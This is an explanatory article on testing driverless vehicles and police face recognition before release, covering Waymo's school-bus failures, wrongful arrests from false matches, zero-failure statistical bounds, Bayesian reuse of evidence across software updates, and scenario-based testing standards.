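# Edge-case and stress testing of driverless vehicles and police AI before release

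## What testing before release has to show

Driverless vehicles and police face recognition go through a series of tests before they operate among the public. Engineers use the tests to find faults while repair is still cheap, and whoever approves the release (a company's safety board, a regulator, a police force) uses them to judge whether the remaining faults are rare and mild enough to accept. Faults in ordinary conditions are easy to find, since bad driving on a clear afternoon shows up within hours. It is harder to find faults in *edge cases*, which are rare situations, or rare combinations of ordinary conditions, in which a system may fail. Testers collect edge cases from experience and also run *stress tests*, in which they make conditions harder than usual to find where the system fails.

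### A driverless taxi and a police face search

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. The software uses cameras and other sensors to predict what nearby vehicles and people will do, and sets the steering, speed and signals. The industry calls this Level 4 automation. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, defines a Level 4 vehicle in its notice *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) as one that handles all the driving without human intervention, but only within restricted areas or conditions.

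An error by a driverless car can hurt its passengers or anyone nearby. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, that the injuries were minor. A collision like this does not by itself prove an error, because a careful human driver might have hit the child too.

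A police face search starts from a *probe image*, a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, a phone or a video doorbell. Software turns the face into a numerical template and scores its similarity to the templates in a *reference database* of known faces. The UK's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports that British forces run over 25,000 searches on it every month. These searches are *retrospective*, meaning they follow an event. In *live* face recognition, a camera scans passers-by and the software compares them with a shorter list, the *watchlist*. In both uses, the software only selects which stored faces to show an officer.

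Errors in police face recognition can harm the next victim of a wanted man the software misses, or an innocent person it mistakes for him. Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, spent a night in jail in August 2024 after a search on grainy surveillance photos returned his face. Police accused him of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home, and the prosecutor later dropped the charges. This account comes from *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), published by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represents Dillon and counts 15 known cases of this kind in the United States.

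### Terms

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo taxi approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the taxi then steered around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and drove away along its other side. Each part of the situation was ordinary, but it was an edge case because it combined a sideways approach, children on foot and a rule that keeps a car still even when there is room to pass. The equivalent in a police face search is a blurred picture of someone who is not in the database but closely resembles someone who is.

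A *scenario* describes how a traffic situation unfolds. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) set out four levels of precision in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. A functional scenario is written in plain language, such as "a taxi meets a school bus that is letting children off". An abstract scenario puts this into machine-readable form. A logical scenario adds ranges, such as an approach speed of 10 to 35 mph. Only a concrete scenario, which fixes every value (25 mph, dry road, stop arm out when the taxi is 40 metres away), can be run as a test. Testers of face recognition can write concrete scenarios too, such as one with a camera three metres up at dusk, a hooded man with his head half turned, and a watchlist of 10,000.

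A system's *operating limits* are the places, speeds, weather and uses it is released for. Vehicle engineers call these limits the "operational design domain", or ODD. The limits can shrink after release. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because they kept entering active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. For live face recognition in Britain, the limits include the time and place of a deployment and the categories of people police may put on the watchlist.

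*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. A car trained on data from dry streets would face this problem on a flooded street. It also occurs when face recognition software that did well on sharp, frontal photographs has to work on poor CCTV footage. POST reports that the error rate of live systems rises by up to 9.3% outside the test environment, but does not say whether this is a rise in percentage points or a proportional one.

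The *match threshold* is the similarity score above which a face recognition system reports a possible match. Some British live systems use 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measures how alike two pictures are, not the probability that they show the same person. Dillon's false match scored 93 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. In a database of millions, some innocent person may well look that much like the suspect. A driverless car has comparable settings, such as how strong the evidence of a school bus must be before the car stops.

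A *false positive* is a report of something that is not there, and a *false negative* is a miss. The car might make a false positive by braking hard for a drifting plastic bag, and a false negative by failing to register the bus's stop arm. In a face search, a false positive is a match to the wrong person, and a false negative is a failure to match someone who is in the database. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the live algorithm that two of the largest users have run. At police settings, it had an 89% chance of picking out someone on the watchlist, missing about one in nine. With a watchlist of 10,000 images, the chance of a false alert was at worst 1 in 6,000.

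### The order of tests

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and must keep monitoring after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Police face recognition has no equally settled sequence of tests. Britain has no statute specific to the technology, though the Home Office requires independent bias tests of the algorithms it supplies or funds. Even so, testing in both fields tends to move from cheap, tightly controlled tests to costly ones under real conditions.

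Testing before release usually begins with a benchmark on stored data. The software processes recorded drives or photographs for which the tester already knows the right answers. The tester can count the errors exactly and repeat the test on every new version. But recorded traffic can't react when the software brakes, so the tester never sees what the braking would have led to. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of the research, notes that tests on stored data and tests in which the system drives can disagree about which inputs cause failures. A photo benchmark is limited in a similar way, because it tests the list of faces the software produces but not how an officer uses that list.

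In simulation, the software drives, and engineers can run a child's dash into the road thousands of times in parallel with nobody at risk. But the road, the sensors and the other road users are all models, and the same survey describes two ways this can make test results misleading. A simulator that is easier than real driving hides failures, and one with faults of its own leads engineers to work on problems that no real car has. Face recognition has only a loose equivalent, in which testers blur or darken good photographs.

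Closed-track tests use real sensors and brakes instead of simulated ones, while the tester still controls the other road users. The BRAKE Report's *New Assessment and Testing Methodology for Vehicle Type Approval* uses the track to check the simulator and to test scenarios that are technically hard, likely to cause severe injury and representative of real traffic. Testers can run only a limited number of scenarios on a track, and they cannot exactly repeat conditions such as low sun. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists this inability to replicate the environment as a weakness of the method. For face recognition, the equivalent is a laboratory test, where testers know every identity and can measure misses as well as false matches.

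A supervised trial puts the system on real streets with a trained person ready to step in. It exposes the system to situations that no one thought to script, but it also gives testers the least control. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) ranks public roads below closed courses for control. Rare events may not occur during the trial, and when the safety driver takes over, testers have to work out afterwards what the car would have done. In a police trial, officers can check the people the system flags, but nobody knows how many wanted people the system missed unless testers have planted volunteers in the crowd.

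Limited release removes the supervisor but keeps the system within narrow operating limits. This is the first stage at which anyone can observe the complete service, and the public bears the risk of whatever earlier stages missed. Waymo's school bus failures came to light at this stage. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software version of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. An older feature was meant to keep the car from blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, so the car drove on. Whatever tests Waymo ran on that version did not prevent the fault from being released. Waymo deployed the version broadly in mid-September, field monitoring caught the first known event on 22 September, and all 3,067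 vehicles had the repair by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The repair also needed testing. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether it had worked, because most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. A system may therefore have to return to an earlier stage of testing after release. After the freeway ban, Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, which returns that part of its service to the supervised stage.

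### How a good average hides a bad failure

Suppose a company tests two versions of its software on the same 10,000 encounters. In 20 of them the car meets a stopped school bus; the other 9,980 are ordinary traffic. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Failures in 9,980 ordinary encounters | Failures in 20 school bus encounters | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20 | 0 | 99.80% |
| New version | 2 | 10 | 99.88% |

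The new version has a better average even though it drives past half of the school buses it encounters, because the average weights each condition by how often it occurs. If a condition *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all encounters and the system fails in a fraction *fᵢ* of those encounters, the overall failure rate is the sum of *pᵢ × fᵢ* over all conditions. School buses have a share of 0.002, so a failure rate of one half adds only 0.001 to the total. Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario in the same way, with an integral in place of the sum.

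Even a rare failure will happen regularly in a large enough fleet. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025. The agency had only one media report of an incident, but based on that mileage and its talks with the company, it judged that others had likely happened earlier.

Face recognition averages can mislead in the same way. The algorithm behind the Police National Database found the right person in 99% of searches where that person was on file, but this figure doesn't measure how often it wrongly matches innocent people who are not on file. In 2025 tests cited by POST, a system used by British police had its highest false positive rate for Black women, at 9.9% with a threshold of 0.8.

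One remedy is to test the rare conditions separately and report each result. This finds faults but doesn't show how often they will cause failures, and Zhao and colleagues warn against treating a long list of repaired faults as proof of safety. They cite an old study of IBM software in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation, so repairing them barely changes the risk. Ordinary driving reveals faults in proportion to how often they cause failures, but showing that serious incidents are rare enough would take millions or billions of miles. Severity also matters, because a rare fault that could endanger schoolchildren deserves more effort than a common one that makes the ride jerky.

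### A system that acts and a system that advises

A driverless car in traffic has to brake or keep going within seconds, and nobody reviews the choice before it takes effect. A police face search produces a lead, which in Britain two people check. A trained operator compares the returned faces with the probe image, and an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator confirms. The UK government therefore maintains that the technology "is not automated decision making". If that is right, testing the algorithm alone covers only part of what leads to an arrest, and the tests need to include the operator and the officer.

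Human review is hard to count as a safeguard unless it has been measured. If 100 searches each put an innocent person at the top of the list and operators reject 90 of them, the other ten become suspects. The rejection rate has to come from trials with real lookalikes, because those are the faces the software retrieves. An operator who easily tells two random strangers apart may do much worse when comparing a face with its closest match among 16 million.

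Later checks can repeat the same error. A restaurant employee picked Dillon's photo out of a line-up, but his lawsuit argues that this was not independent confirmation, because the software had already selected a man who resembled the suspect and the other photos were random fillers. The suit also alleges that police did not tell the court that another employee had called the suspect a regular, or that a licence plate search had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby. Benchmarking the algorithm would not have exposed a flawed line-up or information left out in court. In Britain, the police said they were confident that training and visual checks protect the public from the known bias in the national database's algorithm. The Home Secretary still asked the police inspectorate to assess how well those safeguards work, which suggests that their effectiveness had not been adequately measured.

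The taxi sometimes depends on a person as well. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. A test of the software alone might have scored the stop as a success. Testers of driverless taxis therefore have to include the remote staff, their screens and the wording of the questions whenever the car has time to wait for an answer. When a child runs out from behind a parked SUV, the car has no time to ask, so testers have to judge the software's response alone.

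## Setting the limits of use, the pass mark and the amount of evidence

Nobody can say whether a system has passed its tests until the tester has written down where and how people will use it, what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable. Those choices also determine how many tests the tester needs to run. For the rarest failures, that number can be more than a company can run before release.

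### Writing down the limits and the claim

The table gives an example for a taxi service in one city and for a face search at one threshold. The values are hypothetical except the death rate, which is the current American average.

| | Driverless taxi | Police face search |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Surface streets of one city, up to 45 mph, day and night; no freeways, snow or flooded roads | Retrospective searches in serious crime cases; both eyes visible in the probe image; a database of one million custody photographs |
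| Fixed settings | One software version and one set of sensors | One version of the algorithm and a match threshold of 0.80 |
| One trial | One mile driven | One search for a person who is not in the database |
| Failure | A death in a crash | Any reported match |
| Claim, at 95% confidence | At most 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles | At most 0.5% of searches fail, in each demographic group |

The face search claim concerns the *false positive identification rate* (FPIR), which is the share of searches for people not in the reference database that still return a match. The tester needs a second claim about people who are in the database, because software that never reported a match would have an FPIR of zero. The limits of use should include the size of the database, because every added face is another chance of a false match. A good result on one million photographs therefore doesn't show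 that the software will do well on the far larger Police National Database.

A failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs, so the tester has to record those frequencies as well as the list of permitted conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that drives the same city streets in winter and summer. In that example, 14% of winter scenarios are adverse (rain, darkness, glare), compared with 9% of summer ones. Similarly, the tester of a face search has to record what share of probe images are blurred or taken from above.

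The system also has to be able to recognise any condition that is excluded. A limit such as "no active construction zones" gives no protection if the car can't tell that it is entering one, which was the problem with Waymo's cars on California's freeways.

Each failure record needs to show whether the failure was a false positive or a false negative. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. If the log shows only that four failures occurred in 50,000 decisions, an assessor can't tell whether all four were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such data even when trying to use it cautiously. Sorting the failures takes work because, when the monitor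 brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

### Pass marks for vehicles

The simplest pass mark is "better than the average driver". *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, used this mark. Governments already count road deaths, so testers have a number to compare against. If driverless cars beat that number while replacing typical driving, fewer people should die.

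A pass mark set at the national death rate would change from year to year. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles for 2021 and an estimated 1.10 for 2025, so a car with a rate of 1.30 would have passed in 2021 and failed in 2025. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports the agency's figure for the first half of 2026 as 1.02. The full-year figure is safer to use because the rate has been lower in the first half of the year than in the second every year since 2014.

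The average also covers driving that a taxi service will never do. In the first quarter of 2026, the estimated rate was 0.47 in Minnesota and 1.60 in Mississippi, so a taxi in Minneapolis could beat the national average and still be more dangerous than the drivers around it. The average also includes drunk drivers, who were involved in about 30% of American road deaths in 2024. Excluding those deaths would lower the 2024 rate from 1.19 to roughly 0.83, or slightly more if the miles those drivers covered were also excluded.

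*As good as a careful and competent driver* is a stricter pass mark, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopts it. It excludes drunk and reckless drivers from the comparison, and testers can apply it to a single scenario, whereas a death rate is meaningful only over millions of miles. But no agency publishes a crash rate for careful and competent drivers, so testers have to invent a model driver, and whether a vehicle passes can depend on the details of that model.

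Suppose a child steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph, and braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second. A model driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops after about 17 metres. One who reacts in 1.5 seconds hits the child at about 20 mph. A driverless taxi that hits the child at 10 mph does worse than the first driver but better than the second, and either reaction time is a defensible choice for the model.

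The third mark is *absence of unreasonable risk*. According to Salako and Muhammad, the international standard ISO 21448 provides a framework for arguing that a vehicle avoids unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, meaning hazards that arise even though no part has broken. One example is software that fails to recognise a school bus. A related standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions and rates each hazard by how severe it is, how often the car is exposed to it and how well people can control it.

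Under this pass mark, a company can't offset a danger to schoolchildren against a fall in minor bumps elsewhere. The drawback is that "unreasonable" has no numerical threshold, so two assessors can look at the same evidence and disagree. A company that argues its own case also has an obvious interest in the answer.

Only the average-driver pass mark converts directly into a number of test miles, which is probably why statisticians use it. But if it is the only pass mark, a good average can hide a serious failure.

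### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that every trial has the same probability *p* of failure and that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper limit on *p*, the tester looks for the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

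*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above the limit, a run of this length with no failures would happen at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being safe.

At the 2025 death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, the rule requires about 272 million miles without a death. At the early 2026 rate of 1.02, it requires 294 million, so safer human driving makes the test longer. Testing for crashes takes far fewer miles because they are more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, most of which must be minor because only 77 injuries are reported over the same distance. About 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that driverless vehicles match that rate.

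If a tester runs 600 face searches for people who are not in the database, all from one demographic group, and gets no false matches, the upper limit on the false match rate is 3/600, or 0.5%. Spreading the 600 searches evenly over six groups raises the limit for each group to 3%. Even a rate of 0.5% allows up to 50 false matches in 10,000 such searches.

A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. One false match in the 600 searches therefore means the software fails the 0.5% pass mark. To meet it, the tester would need about 950 searches in total with only that one false match.

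Good systems can also easily fail under this rule. A car exactly as safe as the limit has a 5% chance of completing the required miles without a failure. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has about a 75% chance. A tester who expects the system to be only slightly better than the pass mark should plan for failures and a much longer test.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Ten photographs of the same man are not ten independent trials, because if he has no lookalike in the database, all ten searches will probably return no false match. If a tester runs 600 searches using ten pictures each of 60 people, the real limit may be closer to 3/60, or 5%. A taxi that drives the same quiet loop every day raises the same problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines the effect of an assessor having some doubt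 about independence. As failure-free miles accumulate, that doubt eventually undermines confidence in the result. A few isolated failures can allow confidence to grow again if enough further testing follows.

### Where "hundreds of millions of miles" comes from

Kalra and Paddock made the zero-failure calculation famous. Using the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, they arrived at 275 million miles without a death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's driverless fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

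That was their easiest case, because it assumed that nobody would die. They next asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. Precision depends on the number of deaths counted, and 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. At the human death rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer. If they were 20% safer, 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of proving it, and an 80% chance would require 11 billion. If they were 5% safer, that figure would rise to 215 billion, because a smaller difference is harder to detect.

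Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before release and would also need simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies. They warned that some uncertainty would remain even then.

Fleets have grown since. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were covering in October 2025, 272 million miles would take a little over two and a half years, and eleven billion would still take more than a century. The growth also does little to weaken the original argument, which was about proof before release. Waymo's cars cover that distance because the public is already riding in them.

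### What a software update does to the count

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that test miles support a reliability claim only if the cars drove them with the same version of the software, so every update would set the count of miles back to zero.

Waymo's school bus fault shows how strict the rule would be. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks before a repaired version replaced it in every car. At two million miles a week, the fleet could have covered about 18 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on the death rate would have been 3 divided by 18 million, or about 17 per 100 million miles, which is 15 times the human rate.

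Engineers would like to carry some of the old evidence forward, and Bayesian statistics offers a way. It starts from a *prior*, a probability that expresses what the assessor believed before the test, and updates it with the results. But when there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a few beliefs that he can defend, and the method uses the prior that gives the least favourable result consistent with them.

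In their example, the company aims for a death rate *ε* that is 100 times lower than the human rate *p*. The assessor's confidence that it has succeeded, before any road test, is *θ*. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the car either just meets the goal or is just worse than a human driver. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is:

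*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

If *θ* is 90%, the assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, or 95%. The odds have to grow by a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. If *θ* is 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

So the saving comes almost entirely from the prior belief, and a 90% belief that a car is 100 times safer than people is a lot to assume before it has been on the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that this belief could rest on a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional means. That may be reasonable for faults the backup can detect. It is less convincing for a car that drives smoothly around a school bus, because the manoeuvre need not look like an emergency.

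For an update, the assessor adds a belief *φ* that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million miles without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With 99% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version still needs 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs more miles than the old version did from scratch. This is because the old version started with a 90% belief that it met the engineering goal, while the new one has only the weaker belief that it is no worse. Past a certain point, driving more miles with the old version can increase the number the new one needs, because a better old record gives more weight to the possibility that the old version was exceptionally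 safe and the new one is not.

A figure like 99% would be hard to justify. By the rule of three, a company relying on its record alone would need about 300 past updates, none of which made the car less safe. Waymo's August 2025 update would have ended such a run. For machine-learned software, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes reusing any data from earlier versions as likely infeasible, because nobody can explain well enough what has changed inside the model.

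Carrying evidence across a change of conditions is easier to defend, because the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and test the claim that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in that claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. The benefit of adding more winter scenarios then levels off. Choosing the 90% figure still involves judgement, because summer has less rain but may have more children playing in the street. The researchers leave software updates to future work.

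### The missing statistics of scenario testing

Companies that can't drive enough miles can test selected difficult scenarios instead, which is called *scenario-based testing*. Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025 that this method lacks a statistical foundation. A tester who has run 100,000 scenarios can't tell whether that is enough, or how likely the car is to crash in the next scenario it meets on the road. Some testers stop when they have covered every category of scenario, but the categories are partly arbitrary (speed could be divided into bands of 5 mph or 10 mph), and full coverage doesn't give a crash rate. It is also unclear how much errors in the simulator distort the result.

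Their remedy is to weight the failure rate in each category by that category's share of real encounters, which connects the chosen scenarios to real driving. Within a category, the tester can still concentrate on the most dangerous cases and correct for this afterwards by importance sampling.

Zhao and colleagues also use this model to compare how well chosen scenarios and ordinary miles find faults. Chosen scenarios are better at finding faults in rare situations but can be worse at finding occasional faults in common ones, so a test programme needs both. In a hypothetical example, a budget of 1,000 tests pays for either 1,000 random encounters or ten tests in each of 100 categories. If school bus encounters make up 0.2% of driving and the car fails in half of them, the random encounters have a 37% chance of missing the fault, while the ten school bus tests have a 0.1% chance. If left turns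 make up 20% of driving and the car fails in 1% of them, the random encounters have a 14% chance of missing the fault, while the ten left-turn tests have a 90% chance.

They propose checking whether the simulator gives nearly the same failure rate as the road. In their worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points, but gets 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to only 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, it gives 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and passes. A final run of 50,000 simulated scenarios puts the rate between 2.69% and 2.98%.

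That last range is narrower than the evidence justifies because it describes the simulator. The only link to the road is still the original 500 scenarios, which by themselves are consistent with a rate from about 1.8% to 5%. A simulator can also produce the right number of near misses in the wrong situations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and present their models as a proof of concept.

The check is weakest for the most serious failures. Five hundred road scenarios will almost certainly contain no deaths, so a simulator in which nobody ever died would appear to match the road perfectly. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining the test results with evidence about the simulator's physics and the quality of its development, but they have not yet worked out how. The method also requires knowing how common each category of scenario is, and roadworks or a new school term can change that even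 if the car stays the same. Zhao and colleagues leave open what failure rate per scenario would be acceptable, and whether anyone can derive one from human drivers' crash records.

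## Collecting the rare scenarios to test

Engineers can weight test results by how often each kind of scenario occurs, but only for scenarios they have listed. They draw on several sources for the list because each source leaves out some dangers. They then have to turn each entry into exact tests, and one entry can produce billions of them.

### Sources of scenarios

*Hazard analysis* can begin before a vehicle exists. Engineers ask how each function of the car could fail and who would get hurt. Pedestrian detection, for example, could fail because a parked van hides a child until the last second. The method is limited by what engineers can imagine, and it can easily miss faults that arise between two functions, such as the one behind Waymo's school bus failures.

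Crash records cover dangers that have already hurt someone. *Development of a Framework for Generating Driving Safety Assessment Scenarios* describes earlier work by So and colleagues, who picked out common words in accident descriptions, weighted them by frequency, sorted them by type and combined them into scenarios. That weighting favours ordinary crashes, so a rare word such as "wheelchair" would count for little.

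Crash records also leave out near misses, and they mostly describe human mistakes. Sober drivers seldom enter a closed construction zone on a freeway, so old crash reports would have given little warning that Waymo's cars might.

How common a scenario appears depends on which records the tester uses. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) examined turns at intersections using American crash databases and recorded driving. Turning vehicles made up 13.3% of the vehicles in fatal crashes but 27.3% of those in non-fatal crashes reported to the police. In the recorded driving, they accounted for 19.4% of crashes and 12.7% of near-crashes. Sampling only fatal crashes would therefore give these turns about half the weight that sampling only non-fatal crashes would.

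Recorded driving comes from cars fitted with cameras, radar and other sensors that log ordinary trips. It gives exact speeds and distances for the seconds before a near miss, which a police report rarely does. But serious events are rare even in millions of miles of driving, and finding them takes work. In one study, most of the recordings had no labels for junctions and turns, so the analysts used an algorithm to find them. Analysts won't find situations they don't think to search for.

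Incident reports from driverless fleets can reveal mistakes that human drivers rarely make, but they cover only the places where the fleet has driven and the events that somebody noticed. Lists of wrongful arrests after face searches are also incomplete, because some people may never learn that a face search led the police to them.

Traffic law gives testers clear rules to check, such as stopping at a red light. It is less useful for testing situations where other people break the rules or use informal signals, such as a driver waving a pedestrian across.

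Scenarios listed by experts tend to favour ordinary driving. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) reports a survey of practitioners in which 80% of respondents based their track scenarios on common driving scenes, 57% on driving experience and 40% on traffic law. Of the respondents, 76% had tested lane changes, but only 33% had tested in snow and 28% had tested emergency braking. Two interviewees said that setting up track scenarios often took two weeks to a month, which discourages testers from adding rare ones. The survey is five years old, so practice may have changed.

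### From a sentence to an exact test

*Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) gives parameter ranges for a pedestrian or cyclist crossing in front of a car. The functional scenario is the single sentence "a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of the car". The logical scenario gives each of five parameters a range, divided into steps. Choosing one value for each parameter, as in the last column, produces a concrete scenario.

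| Parameter | Range | Number of values | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 20 to 50 km/h | 7 | 40 km/h |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0.5 to 2.5 m/s | 5 | 2 m/s |
| Angle of approach | 30 to 100 degrees | 8 | 90 degrees |
| Distance from the car | 10 to 50 m | 9 | 20 m |
| Time of appearance | 0 to 5 s | 6 | 1 s |

The tester still has to add a condition for passing, such as "the car stops without touching the pedestrian". The German PEGASUS project treats the finished test case as a separate level after the concrete scenario, according to *Development of Test Cases for Automated Vehicle Driving Safety Assessment*.

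Each step can leave out part of what makes a scenario dangerous. One scenario in the study is a running child, but the highest pedestrian speed in the table is a jogging pace, and many children run faster. Chandra Shekar and Arab also used a language model to turn descriptions into simulation code. In a check of 200 generated scenarios, they reported 91.5% agreement between code and description, so roughly one in twelve may have tested something other than what the engineers intended.

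Testers can set the ranges from recorded traffic, but they must then decide how much of the extremes to include. A UN regulation requires automated vehicles to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes one approach that treats a range holding 99% of the distribution as foreseeable. If a tester applied such a range separately to ten independent parameters, about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of real encounters would have at least one value outside its range.

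The number of tests is found by multiplying together the number of values for each parameter. The crossing gives 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations. Chandra Shekar and Arab needed 20 to 25 seconds of computing for each run, so one computer could finish them all in about four days. Adding rain, low sun, a parked van, a second pedestrian and the grip of the road would bring the total to ten parameters. With ten values each, they would require 10¹⁰ (ten billion) tests. At 20 seconds per test, a thousand computers would need more than six years, and a software update could require running all the tests again.

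Many of those tests would reveal little. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop even if it brakes hard immediately, so it can't stop for a pedestrian 10 metres ahead. Almost any working car would pass at 20 km/h with the pedestrian 50 metres ahead. Automated search methods try to find the informative tests between these extremes.

Testers can also settle for covering every *pair* of values. With ten parameters that each have ten values, about 120 well-chosen tests are enough. But any three parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, and 120 tests can include at most 120 of them. If the car fails only when a child runs out, the sun is low and a van blocks the view, this method will probably miss the failure.

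### Known and unknown hazards

The standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) divides scenarios into four areas, based on whether developers know about a scenario and whether the system behaves dangerously in it. The aim is to shrink the two hazardous areas, known and unknown.

Engineers can reduce known hazards by changing the software or by excluding the hazardous situations from the vehicle's operating limits. They have to find unknown hazards before they can reduce them. A Waymo taxi steering around a stopped school bus was an unknown hazard until someone saw it happen and the company could try to fix it.

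The standard has separate sections on evaluating known and unknown scenarios. For known scenarios, testers check the vehicle's sensing, planning and control, then the complete system, and assess the remaining risk. Unknown scenarios are harder to assess because testers can't tell how many hazards remain, even after finding new ones. A software update can also create new hazards.

ISO 34502 describes a process for scenario-based safety evaluation. De Gelder and colleagues note that it emphasises perception, planning and control, and testers can use these three categories to look for missing scenarios. At a pedestrian crossing, low sun could hide the pedestrian from the cameras, the software could wrongly predict that she will wait, or wet leaves could lengthen the braking distance. The standard's annexes also cover random testing to find unknown critical scenarios and whether traffic data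 are sufficient to set parameter ranges (ISO, 2022). ISO 34505, published in June 2025, covers the next step, which BSI's *BS ISO 34505:2025* (2025) lists as "scenario evaluation and test case generation".

### What coverage measures

SUNRISE, a European research project, developed a framework that takes a vehicle from the collection of scenarios to a decision on its safety and then to monitoring on the road. De Gelder and colleagues reviewed the measures that testers can use within it. Three of them are easy to confuse:

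- *Criticality* is how dangerous a scenario is.
- *Complexity* is how hard the scenario is for a driver or an automated system to handle.
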